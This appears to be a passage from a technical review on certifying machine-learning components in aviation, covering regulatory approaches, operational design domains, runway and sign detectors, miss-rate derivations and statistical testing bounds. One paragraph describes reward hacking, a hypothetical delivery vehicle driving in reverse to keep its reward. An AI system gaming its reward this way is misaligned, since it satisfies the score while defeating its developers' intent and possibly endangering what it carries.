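A cruise-altitude adviser at Level D is a much easier case than a camera that looks for other aircraft, so these cases don't show that the American approach works and the European one does not. EASA has also been more open about what it will ask of applicants, who can read its concept papers years before they apply. An FAA issue paper settles one applicant's case, so the next company may learn less from it, and Bezzecchi and colleagues want both agencies to publish more of their project-level guidance. The FAA's method, however, lets the regulator examine a real network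 and real test results early, and may reveal that some general objectives are unnecessary for simple functions.

EASA and the FAA also differ less than the labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" suggest. EASA was applying special conditions to individual projects in 2022, before its general rules existed, and the FAA expects to rely on industry standards once they are ready. Both agencies are starting with frozen models in less critical functions. For now, Bezzecchi and colleagues advise manufacturers to build components in modules that can meet the stricter of the two agencies' requirements, and warn that doing the certification work twice could make some useful systems too expensive to field.

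## How can the required behaviour of a learned component be specified?

A learned component is specified by its training data and its operational design domain (ODD) instead of detailed requirements. A few functions do have a detailed specification. In collision avoidance, for instance, existing tables already give the advice for every encounter and a network only has to reproduce them, but no such table exists for detecting runways in camera images.

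### Why nobody can write the rule for a runway

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tried to specify the runway detector in a camera-based landing system. A network draws a box around the runway in each image from a camera in the aeroplane's nose. Later stages find the runway's corners inside the box and work out the aeroplane's position. The team, which included engineers from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, asked which features a person relies on to recognise a runway.

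A runway must have a four-sided shape, a clear edge against the surrounding ground, and the main painted markings. A control tower or a parallel taxiway helps to identify it but may be missing. The colour of the nearby fields should make no difference. Cars or a central divider should rule out a runway, because they belong to a highway.

A rule that defines a runway as a four-sided shape with clear edges and markings would reject real runways seen from several kilometres away, because the markings would be too small to see. If the rule left out the markings, it would accept a stretch of highway. Engineers would also have to define "edge" and "marking" as patterns of pixels, including in haze and snow, which raises the same problem as defining a runway.

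Developers therefore supply examples. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, compare this approach with the layers of requirements in conventional software. Engineers still write the top-level requirement in words and derive from it requirements for the data and for the model's performance. The data then serve as the low-level requirements, with each labelled image giving the right output for one input. Training produces a general rule that connects these examples, but nobody has written down or approved that rule.

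The labels also determine what counts as an error. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, trained two detectors on images of large airports, where several runways may be in view at once. They trained one to detect only runways that the aeroplane was properly placed to land on, and the other to include runways for which the aeroplane was slightly outside the approach limits. On the same images, the second detector scored 0.87 out of 1 on a common measure of detection quality when the extra runways counted as mistakes, and 0.97 when they counted as correct.

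### Parameters, ranges and how they combine

The ODD is meant to set a boundary on these many examples. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe it by listing parameters, the range allowed for each and, where it matters, how often each value occurs. Some parameters concern the surroundings, such as temperature or image brightness. Others concern the aircraft, such as its speed, altitude and health. Health parameters include whether the component must cope with a failed sensor.

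For the runway detector, Cappi's team started with the geometry of a landing, using six parameters to describe the aeroplane's position relative to the runway and its orientation. Two years later, Bougacha's team revised the ranges of these parameters for the same task.

| Parameter | Range in 2024 | Range in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.15 to 5.6 km | 0.28 to 6 km |
| Angle of descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
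| Sideways angle from the centreline | 4° either side | 3° either side |
| Heading relative to the runway (yaw) | 10° either side | 24° either side far out, 18.5° close in |
| Nose up or down (pitch) | 8° down to level | 15° down to 5° up |
| Bank (roll) | 10° either side | 30° either side far out, narrowing to 10° |

The teams measured distance and descent angle from slightly different points on the runway, so the columns do not match exactly. But most of the ranges changed between 2024 and 2026 even though the approach did not. The ranges reflect the engineers' judgement about which situations the detector should handle.

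Practical limits also shaped the ODD. An object detector cannot easily tell which of two parallel runways the crew intends to use, so Cappi and colleagues restricted the task to images with one candidate runway. They also required the whole runway to be visible and to have the striped threshold markings that pilots call piano keys. Their image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not simulate bad weather or a realistic night, so they required clear daylight. A later version of their generator could also use a flight simulator, which removed the reason for the daylight and weather restriction.

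Each restriction makes the detector easier to specify but less useful. About 80% of commercial air traffic uses airports with two or more runways, according to Bougacha and colleagues, but the original data set covered only airports with one. A detector could therefore meet its specification and still be of little use to an airline. The engineers who design the rest of the aircraft also need to know the restrictions, because the system must switch the detector off, or the crew must ignore it, whenever the aeroplane leaves the ODD.

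Ranges alone can also include situations that never happen. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a component that works during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Those two ranges form a rectangle, and one corner represents an aeroplane standing still at 15,000 feet. No runway is that high, so the developers should exclude that corner.

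They also need to know which combinations of conditions are common. Suppose that 10% of a sign detector's images have a low sun and 10% show a worn sign. If the two conditions are unrelated, 1% of the images have both. That share would be 10% if every worn sign stood in low sun, and zero if none did. Only the joint distribution, which gives the frequency of each combination, distinguishes these cases. The failure probability in Pai's formula depends on it because the formula weights every input by how often it occurs.

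In practice, developers often check one parameter at a time. Cappi's team compared training and test images by the runway's position, size and shape in the picture, and plotted the aeroplane's positions in three dimensions. For the 2026 data set, Bougacha's team sampled each parameter evenly across its range, with ten positions per segment of the approach for every runway. Even sampling covers the edges of the range as densely as the middle, but airliners spend most of their approaches near the middle. An error rate measured on these images is therefore an average over the ODD and may differ from the rate over real flights.

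### What the description leaves out

The procedure in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* sets out the ODD in a table with a row for each attribute. The columns give the attribute's range, its distribution, whether the ODD includes or excludes it, and, where possible, which sensor supplies it. Developers assume that any attribute missing from the table has no effect on the system, and they must validate that assumption later. If the table omits the wear of the paint on a sign, for example, they must show that this wear does not affect the system.

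The take-off example shows two ways such a claim can be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the developers overlooked this, the component will meet speeds outside its ODD, but a simple check on speed can catch the problem. An error involving air temperature is harder to catch. The ODD lists only speed and altitude, and the developers may have collected all their data in similar weather. On a much warmer day, the speed and altitude can both be within range, yet the component can give a response suited to cooler weather. Kaakai's team calls such inputs "novelty" data and warns that monitoring in flight may be unable to detect them. If the designers had known to measure temperature, they would have included it in the ODD.

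For cameras, the missing parameter may be one that nobody has named. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same approaches with five sources of imagery, three virtual globes and two flight simulators. The airports, positions and times of day were the same, so the five sets of images were nearly identical by the parameters of the ODD. Yet a detector trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane and poorly on the other four. The team suspects that X-Plane's runway models and surface textures are the cause. Training on all five sources together gave the best average result, which suggests that variety helps, but a developer still cannot tell from this which property of a real camera's images will matter next.

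### From a safety objective to a miss rate

The ODD defines where a component should work, but developers also need to know how well it must work there. Pai derives a performance target for the "No Entry" sign detector in an aircraft emergency braking system. The derivation covers only the warning to the crew, not automatic braking.

A missed warning is a minor failure condition, so its safety objective is about 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety assessment allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the detector misses, and halves this because an average flight passes two signs. The resulting limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or two missed signs in every 10,000 taxi operations.

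The system has about 1.2 seconds to find each sign. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aeroplane covers about 15 metres a second, and the detector must see the sign from no more than 85 metres away. The pilot's three-second reaction uses up 46 metres and braking another 20, which leaves about 19 metres for detection. The system examines twelve images in this window and confirms a sign if the network detects one in at least six of them, consecutive or not, so it misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more.

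Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images fail independently, the binomial formula gives the probability of missing the sign altogether:

Pr(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here i is the number of images in which the network misses the sign, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose those i images from the twelve. C(12, 7) is 792, so with p = 0.1 the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight misses add about 3 × 10⁻⁶, and nine or more add very little. The total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

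The formula reaches the limit at a miss rate of about 0.124. Pai chooses 0.1, which leaves a margin, and requires that the network miss the sign in at most 10% of images. This requirement is modest because, on these assumptions, a network that fails on one image in ten can be used in a system that fails on one sign in 20,000.

The answer depends heavily on the confirmation rule. If the system needed seven detections instead of six, the same network would miss 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs and exceed the limit. With five, it would miss 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. An earlier analysis of the same braking system used a rougher formula and settled on five detections and a miss rate of 0.19. Under the binomial formula, that combination would miss about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice Pai's limit.

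A lenient rule looks attractive in these figures because the derivation leaves out false alarms. Pai assumes that nothing else in view resembles a "No Entry" sign and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. If a rule requires fewer detections to trigger a warning, a few mistaken ones can do so more easily, so a complete derivation would have to limit both missed signs and false alarms.

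### Twelve images of the same sign

The binomial formula assumes that each image is an independent chance to detect the sign. But the twelve images come from little more than a second of taxiing. They have the same sunlight, rain on the lens and worn paint, so whatever makes the network miss the sign in one image will probably still be present in the next.

In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all twelve. The system then misses the sign with a probability of 0.1, which is 500 times the limit, even though the network still meets its requirement of missing the sign in at most 10% of images.

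A milder case also exceeds the limit. Suppose the detector that misses 60% against a low sun and about 0.7% overall has those miss rates per image. Its average is far better than Pai requires. But in low sun, the chance of seven or more misses in one encounter is about two in three, even if the misses are independent, so the system misses about 0.67% of all signs.

| How the misses occur | Missed images, on average | Missed signs | Compared with the limit |
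|---|---|---|---|
| Independently in every image | 10% | 0.005% | A quarter |
| In all twelve images or none | 10% | 10% | 500 times |
| Mostly in low sun | 0.7% | 0.67% | 33 times |

Pai recognises that the images are not independent but gives two reasons for assuming they are. First, random failure lies between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, a network that is consistently wrong. Since the requirements follow mathematically from the safety objective, a network that meets them all should meet the objective too. Second, the binomial formula is used only to set the requirements. Engineers must verify the finished component on real sequences of related images and may not use the formula to show that it passes.

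The restriction on verification is sound, and it keeps the method valid because Pai's list of requirements includes the original limit on missed signs. The claim about random failure is weaker. In the table, the last two networks meet the requirement for single images but still exceed the limit on missed signs. The requirement isn't strictly necessary either, since a network that missed exactly four images in every twelve would have a miss rate of 33% and never miss a sign. The figure of 0.1 is therefore best treated as a design target that helps developers choose a network. The safety case must depend on the rate of missed signs, which takes far more data to confirm because each approach counts as only one trial.

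### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Pai's method starts from a failure that someone has already identified. A complete specification would also have to cover behaviour that nobody has thought of. The FAA began work on a broader approach in 2016, called the Overarching Properties. It aimed to find the smallest set of properties that would justify certifying a product, whatever technology the product uses. By 2019 there were three:

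- Intent means that the behaviour engineers have defined is a correct and complete account of the behaviour they want.
- Correctness means that the product does what they defined, in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond what the definition requires has no unacceptable effect on safety.

For the altitude alert, intent covers the choice of 300 feet, and correctness covers the code that compares the aeroplane's altitude with it. Innocuity covers any leftover code, which engineers can find with structural coverage and remove. Innocuity is much harder to show for a neural network, because nobody can identify the weights that the requirement does not need.

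*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls the properties too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance. An applicant has to break each property down into smaller claims until evidence can support each claim directly. This takes work, and the authority has to agree to the result, but it makes claims without evidence easy to spot, which is useful for new technology.

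### The ADIMA detection system

Luettig and colleagues, at the University of Stuttgart, applied the properties to their own system, ADIMA, which lets an aircraft computer identify the device connected to each of its outputs without extra hardware. They tested it with light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in four colours. ADIMA measures the voltage across a device at several currents, which gives a curve that differs by colour. The team considered using it for cabin lighting, at Level D, and emergency lighting, at Level A. Mistaking another device for a light could start a fire, so the team graded that failure as catastrophic.

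ADIMA contains two small networks. A classifier names the LED's colour. An autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, checks whether the curve resembles those it was trained on. If the rebuilt curve differs too much from the original, the system refuses to classify the device. The team trained both networks on 20 LEDs of each colour and measured each LED 20 times.

The classifier made no mistakes on these data. But when the team connected motors or left an output empty, the classifier still named a colour every time, usually with almost complete confidence. It also identified only 83% of artificially aged LEDs correctly. The autoencoder detected the motors and the empty outputs, so the two together worked much better than the classifier alone.

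The team then tested ADIMA at different temperatures and with different cable lengths. The temperature tests turned out to include a different type of green LED, whose curve resembled that of a blue one. The classifier labelled it blue, and the autoencoder did not flag it as unusual, because the curve was normal for a blue LED. The requirement used the word "green", but the data had defined green as the electrical behaviour of one type of LED, and both networks behaved as the data specified.

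A wrong colour is harmless in a cabin light, but the same kind of error would matter more in a runway detector whose images all showed runways with one kind of surface. Its developers might have no more warning than the Stuttgart team did.

Several claims in the team's argument for emergency lighting lacked support. For intent, the team could not show that its list of ODD parameters was complete, or that it had thought of every device someone might connect. For correctness, it had no measure of how much test data would be enough. For innocuity, it listed the known sources of trouble, such as noisy inputs, unfamiliar devices and gradual changes in the data, but could not show that the list was complete.

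The team also compared ADIMA with EASA's 2024 objectives. It found working with them similar to working with DO-178C and could show how its work covered many of them. But it knew of no reliable method for meeting one objective, which requires applicants to confirm that the ODD and data sets are appropriate. ADIMA is a research project and no authority has approved it. It is also about as simple as a learned component can be, since a single feature was enough to tell the four colours apart and the relevant physics is well understood. If experts cannot show that the ODD for four kinds of LED is complete, the developers of a camera system will find it much harder.

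### Rewards as specifications

Reinforcement learning has no labelled answers, so developers have to express their intent through the reward function, the formula that scores what the system does. This function only ranks behaviours against each other and does not define which ones are acceptable, although its short, readable form might seem closer to a written requirement than a folder of images is.

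Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, show the difference with a simulated delivery vehicle. In at least 60% of missions, the vehicle has to reach its goal before its energy runs out. It may spend no more than about 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and it may hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

None of those numbers appears in the reward. The vehicle earns points for getting closer to the goal, loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone, and loses 10 for a collision. One collision therefore carries the same penalty as a hundred steps in an unsafe zone, a ratio that no safety requirement specifies. Developers choose such weights partly to make training work, and the finished system's behaviour depends on them.

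The trained vehicle passed its developers' 1,000 random trials, reaching the goal in 60.2% and hitting the obstacle in 7.6%. A separate team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. It reached the goal in 57.6% of them and spent an average of 23 steps in unsafe zones, so it failed two of its three requirements. The developers had no access to this test plan while building the system, so they could not tune the vehicle to pass it.

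Even the successful trials don't show that every mission met the requirement, which limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission. The team reported an average of 16 steps over all missions, so some missions could have gone well over 20 steps and the trial would still have counted as successful.

A system may also earn a high reward in a way its developers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse. The reward doesn't depend on direction, so reversing doesn't lower it, but the goods on board might not be safe. They advise using the reward to track whether training is making progress, and judging the finished system by separate measures chosen for the task.

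An aircraft controller would have more detailed requirements and much more testing than the simulated ground vehicle in the experiment, but the difficulty with the reward would remain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) proposes applying the Overarching Properties to such controllers, which would require their developers to show that the intended behaviour is defined correctly and completely. A reward function could be part of that definition, but the developers would have to specify the limits it leaves out separately.

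### Do the data express the intent?

An engineer who reads the requirement for the altitude alert can object that 300 feet is too much. Nobody can review a data set that way, but reviewers can check the labels, count the images from each airport and compare distributions. When Cappi and colleagues did this, they found that few of their images showed a runway filling much of the picture, as it does just before landing. Such checks find gaps only in the properties that someone decided to measure, so they cannot reveal a misleading pattern in any other property.

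Cappi's team suggests working backwards from the trained model. Explanation methods, which estimate which parts of an image most influenced a result, could show what the model relied on when it found a runway. Engineers would then compare this with their own list of features. Tyre marks, for example, are a useful clue, but the model must also work on runways with few of them. If the model relied on the colour of the fields, it would have learned something unintended from the training data, and the engineers would have to change that data.

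This is a promising way to compare data with intent, but the team proposed it without testing it. Luettig and colleagues caution that many explanation methods explain only one decision at a time, and that those describing a whole model can miss its behaviour in rare cases. Developers also do not know how often reviewers would find a misleading clue planted in a data set, even with good tools.

Large general-purpose AI models could help write specifications by turning regulations and design documents into precise formulas. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) supports this use but warns that a well-formed formula can still misstate the original requirement, omit an exception or assume something untrue about the equipment, so it recommends that people review the formulas and check them against evidence. Using the models would speed up the writing,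 but the reviewers would still have to know what the engineers meant.

Finding unintended behaviour is harder still. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) warns that training may introduce behaviour that the usual development activities can neither measure nor prevent. Researchers have tried to adapt structural coverage by counting the neurons that tests activate, much as they would count the lines of code that tests execute. Luettig's team reports that this does not cover a network's behaviour in the way that structural coverage does for conventional code.

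Engineers can instead search for inputs that lie within the ODD but differ from the training data, and examine what the model does with them. A person still has to decide whether each result is acceptable. This is easy when a detector misses a runway in plain view. It would be harder if engineers found that the delivery vehicle drives in reverse, because only someone who knows how the goods are loaded can say whether that is dangerous.

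## How much can testing show about unseen conditions?

Once developers have agreed on what counts as an error, they still have to show how rarely the component will make one in service. They can test it only on a sample of the conditions it will meet. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the error rate, but the estimate applies to service only if the sample resembles service conditions, which is much harder to show.

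### Three billion hours without a failure

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot demonstrate the failure rates that aviation requires for catastrophic conditions. Butler and Finelli wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Both papers concern conventional software, but the same arithmetic applies to learned components.

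Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit L need a test so long that a system failing at rate L would have at most a 5% chance of passing it:

e^(−LT) ≤ 0.05, which gives T ≥ ln(20) ÷ L, or about 3 ÷ L

For L = 10⁻⁹ per hour, T is about 3 × 10⁹ hours. The table shows T for each severity and how long 100 test aeroplanes would take to reach it if each flew 3,000 hours a year.

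| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

If the system fails once during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 ÷ L. Correcting the fault creates a new version, so the developers usually have to start counting again.

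Butler and Finelli also considered a design in which several teams write separate versions of a program. If the versions failed independently, engineers could test each one for a feasible time and multiply their failure probabilities. But the engineers would first have to show that the failures are independent, and testing for that takes as long as testing the combined system.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone with no prior opinion of a system who has watched it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore has to come mostly from other evidence, such as a simple design and a rigorous development process. A learned component has less of that evidence because it lacks detailed requirements, so its approval has to depend more on tests.

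The amount of testing needed is manageable for the less critical functions where manufacturers plan to start. For example, the "No Entry" sign detector for the emergency braking system must miss no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs. About 15,000 encounters without a miss would show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, if the encounters were independent and typical of service.

### How many test images are enough?

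A network that examines single images will make some mistakes, so developers count the errors and ask how far the count could be from the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from probability theory, gives an answer that holds for any true rate. If R is the true error rate and R̂ is the rate measured on n independent samples, then

Pr(|R − R̂| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here ε is the tolerance, the largest difference the developers will accept. If they also choose δ, an upper limit on the probability of exceeding that tolerance, they can solve for the number of samples:

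n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ 2ε²

Pai applies this to the sign detector. The network may miss at most 10% of images in testing, and the safety objective would still hold at a true miss rate of 12.4%. Pai sets the tolerance to half of that gap, 0.012, and δ to 10⁻³. Dividing 7.601 by 0.000288 then gives 26,393 images.

The formula squares the tolerance, so a tolerance ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples. A tolerance of 10⁻⁵ needs about 3.8 × 10¹⁰ images. At one independent image a second, collecting them would take about 1,200 years.

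Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it also covers error rates near 50%, where measurements vary most. Pai notes that a normal approximation can give a smaller sample size if its assumptions hold. For a miss rate near 10%, the approximation would require about 6,800 images instead of 26,393. The reduction is larger for rare errors. If developers tested 690,000 independent samples and found no errors, they could rule out an error rate above 10⁻⁵ with 99.9% confidence.

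The formula also applies only if developers fix the model before the test. Suppose they try 1,000 versions on the same test images and keep the best. Part of that version's score is probably luck, and a bound that covers all 1,000 versions needs about 50,000 images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, warns that developers lose the guarantee unless they carefully control such repeated testing.

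Performance on the training images is much weaker evidence, because training selects one network from all those the weights could define. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. To cover them all, the bound needs about 77 billion images. With a more realistic 100,000 images, the tolerance is larger than 1, so the bound allows any error rate from 0% to 100%.

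Researchers have devised more refined bounds that take account of a network's structure or of how it was trained. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, tried several of them during a two-year project for EASA that ended in 2024. The team came from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, and it worked on three aviation tasks:

- transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with at most 10% of words wrong despite noise and French or Chinese accents
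- finding lightning damage and dents in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy
- reproducing the advice tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, with a neural network

The bounds were precise for networks of moderate size, which gave the team some confidence that the test results would hold on new data, but they were inconclusive for deep networks. The team also warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that looks better by such a measure may do worse on new data. Camera systems use deep networks, so for now their developers have to rely on held-back test images.

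### Why fifteen minutes of video is not enough

A camera that records 30 images a second collects 26,393 images in less than 15 minutes, but they might all show one airport on one evening through the same lens. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, and successive video frames are no more independent than the twelve images of one sign.

In the extreme case, where the network gives the same result for all twelve images of a sign, the 26,393 images give only about 2,200 independent results, and the tolerance grows from 0.012 to 0.042. A network that missed 10% of the test images could then have a true miss rate of 14%, above Pai's limit of 12.4%.

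Encounters at the same airport can also be related, because its signs may have the same paint, lighting and background. If errors depend mainly on the airport, the effective sample size is closer to the number of airports than to the number of encounters. To be 95% confident that the detector has trouble at fewer than one airport in twenty, developers would need to test it at 59 randomly chosen airports and find no trouble at any of them. Choosing airports at random is harder than flying to those that are nearby or willing to cooperate.

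### Results at unseen airports and at night

Researchers have tested runway detectors at airports missing from the training data. Much of this work uses LARD, a public collection of images for camera-based landing. The first version, introduced in *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), consists mostly of synthetic images, with some hand-labelled frames from real landings.

For the second version, Bougacha and colleagues used about half of the airports for training and kept the rest for testing. A detector trained this way scored 0.97 out of 1 at the unseen airports. A detection counted as correct if the predicted box and the true box overlapped by at least half. With a required overlap of 75%, the score was 0.81. The stricter score matters for landing because the later stages use only what is inside the box.

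These results at new airports are encouraging, but the test images came from the same five globes and simulators as the training images, so their style was not new. The team also gives no score for the same detector at its training airports, so it is unknown how much performance drops at a new airport.

In a separate experiment on unfamiliar styles, the team trained detectors on four of the five image sources and tested them on the fifth. These detectors did better than most detectors trained on a single source and nearly as well as one trained on all five. A real camera would be a sixth source, and the experiment does not show how well a detector would perform with it.

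The team also filtered its data. It started with the 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 because the available imagery was poor. It then discarded about a quarter of the planned images, mostly for faults such as badly distorted markings. Discarding these images makes sense when the faults come from the imagery and not from the runway, but the remaining test images are cleaner than a random selection would be.

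Tests on real photographs show a larger drop. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), of Airbus and the aerospace university ISAE-SUPAERO, trained one detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports. They trained others on 10,000 images from the simulator X-Plane, half day and half night, or on the real and simulated images combined. They tested all the detectors on 200 real daytime and 200 real night images from eight other airports. The scores run from 0 to 100 and account for missed runways, false detections and how closely the boxes fit.

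| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both sets mixed | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both sets, with extra training to represent real and synthetic runways alike | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The score fell from 58.6 by day to 15.2 at night, a drop the developers could not have predicted from the daytime score. A runway keeps its shape at night, but its lights replace the colours and textures visible by day. Synthetic night images recovered about two-thirds of the loss, though every detector remained much worse at night than by day.

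The test covered only eight airports, so the small differences between the last three night scores mean little, but the drop from 58.6 to 15.2 is too large to dismiss for that reason. The remedy also depended on the team knowing that night images were missing, and a team can't generate images of a condition it hasn't thought of.

### Are the data complete?

Developers would like to check their data for missing conditions before they train a model. The MLEAP team reviewed more than 80 publications and tools on this subject and identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. It tried the most promising methods on small practice sets, then on larger ones, and finally on the aviation tasks.

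Galibert and colleagues found methods that gave useful information about tables and images, but their experiments on speech were not helpful. None of the methods could isolate the effects of even a few factors, and experts had to interpret every result. The team explains that an objective measure would require knowing the full range of conditions the system will encounter and how often each occurs, and developers who knew that would hardly need the measure.

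Completeness can also conflict with representativeness. The network needs extra examples of rare conditions to learn them, but the data then no longer match how often those conditions occur in service. The team tried two ways of compensating for unbalanced data in the ACAS Xu task, and neither clearly improved generalisation.

For testing, developers can reduce this conflict by measuring each condition separately. Suppose low sun affects 1% of sign encounters. About 300 low-sun encounters without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses fewer than 1% of signs in low sun. If developers sampled encounters at random, they would need about 30,000 to obtain those 300. After measuring the miss rate for each condition, developers can multiply it by the condition's frequency in service and add up the results to estimate the overall miss rate. This method requires much less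 flying, but developers still need the true frequencies and a complete list of conditions.

The EASA-Daedalean studies of two camera systems, one for landing guidance and one for detecting other aircraft, reached a similar view. Cima and colleagues describe an incomplete account of the operating conditions as one of the most common pitfalls in real applications. They retell a well-known story, which may not be true, about a tank detector that learned to recognise the time of day because the photographs with and without tanks were taken at different times. Developers can catch that error by checking that each time of day appears equally often with and without a tank.

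A mistake from an internal demonstration would have been harder to catch that way. A network built to detect aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images showed R66 helicopters, whose rotor rests on a triangular part that looks like a cone. More test photographs of R66s would not have exposed the problem, because a network that relied on the triangle would have passed. Cima and colleagues suggest using explanation methods to look for such shortcuts, but add that developers who apply these methods blindly may gain false confidence.

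Developers also test robustness, which is whether the model keeps working when something disturbs its inputs. For example, they might add noise to an image or darken it, then check that the detector still finds the runway. Galibert and colleagues report that current methods can mostly establish robustness only near particular inputs. If a detector finds a runway in one photograph at every brightness from 90% to 110%, that result applies to the photograph within that range, but not to photographs of other runways.

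Machine-learning researchers usually report robustness separately from the ordinary error rate. Pai argues that safety engineers should combine the two, because the component will also encounter dirty lenses and noisy sensors in service. This seems right for a safety assessment, since a missed sign has the same effect whether a smudge or an unfamiliar shade of red caused it. But developers must then also estimate how often smudges occur.

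### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Test data will always omit some conditions, so a system can check each input in service for signs that it differs from the development data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The detector scores how unusual each image is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

Cima and colleagues discuss two approaches. Engineers can list measurable parameters, such as brightness or the height of the sun, and compare their values with those in the development data. The result is easy to understand but covers only the parameters on the list. They can also train a second model to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This can pick up differences nobody has named, but its decisions are harder to interpret. Both approaches are statistical tests, and neither can give a definite yes or no.

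Developers can control the rate of false alarms. If they set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary images exceed it, about 1% of later ordinary images will too, as long as conditions stay the same. At ten images a second, that would flag about 360 ordinary images an hour. Developers may therefore be tempted to raise the threshold, which would catch fewer unfamiliar images.

No similar guarantee exists for unfamiliar images. Developers can test the detector on snow, smoke or images from another simulator, but success on those does not show how often it will catch other kinds of unfamiliar images. The Stuttgart team's autoencoder, for example, caught motors and empty outputs but not the new type of green LED.

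A check on single images also cannot detect a change in how often familiar conditions occur. The sign detector misses about 0.7% of signs at an ordinary airport and 12% at an airport where low sun is common. Its training data included low sun, so none of the images at the second airport is unfamiliar. Engineers could notice the change by recording the sun's position over many flights. In 30 encounters, they would expect about six with low sun instead of none or one. But by then the aircraft would already have made those encounters with a detector much worse than its test results suggested.

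### Conformal prediction

Developers can attach a margin of error to each answer instead of deciding whether an input is familiar. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the margin so that it contains the correct answer with a stated probability. MLEAP recommends it as a supplement to generalisation bounds, and Bougacha and colleagues report that other researchers have already applied it to runway detectors.

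Suppose developers want boxes that contain the whole runway in 95% of images. They could proceed as follows:

1. They set aside 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image, they measure how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the runway.
3. They sort the 999 results and take the 950th smallest, which might be 12 pixels.
4. In service, the system enlarges every box by 12 pixels.

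If the next image comes from the same mix of conditions as the 999, the growth it needs is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking, so the probability that 12 pixels will be enough is at least 950 in 1,000. In general, with n images and an allowed error rate of α, developers take the result at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method works for any network because a poor one gets a larger margin, but if a network often fails to produce a box at all, no margin is large enough.

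The guarantee is an average over all conditions. Suppose low sun occurs in 5% of images, and the enlarged box contains the runway in 38% of those and 98% of the others. The average is the guaranteed 95%, even though the system fails in most low-sun images. At an airport where low sun occurs in 20% of images, a box enlarged by the same margin contains the runway in only 86% of images. The margin was calculated correctly, but for a different mix of conditions. If developers knew the new frequency in advance, they could give low-sun images more weight when choosing the margin.

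Small error rates also require many images. For an allowed error rate of one in a million, the method needs at least 999,999, because a smaller set has no result at the required position in the ranking. Using consecutive video frames doesn't solve this problem, because the ranking argument requires that the new image could equally well have been any of the others. Conformal prediction is useful for expressing everyday uncertainty, such as how far to trust the edge of a box, but it doesn't make it easier to demonstrate error rates of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹.

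### When can a simulated flight stand in for a real one?

Simulators can provide millions of approaches and repeat dangerous conditions safely. An applicant may therefore ask for simulation credit, where the authority accepts simulated flights in place of some real ones. The applicant then has to show that the component makes the same errors in the simulator as it would in the air.

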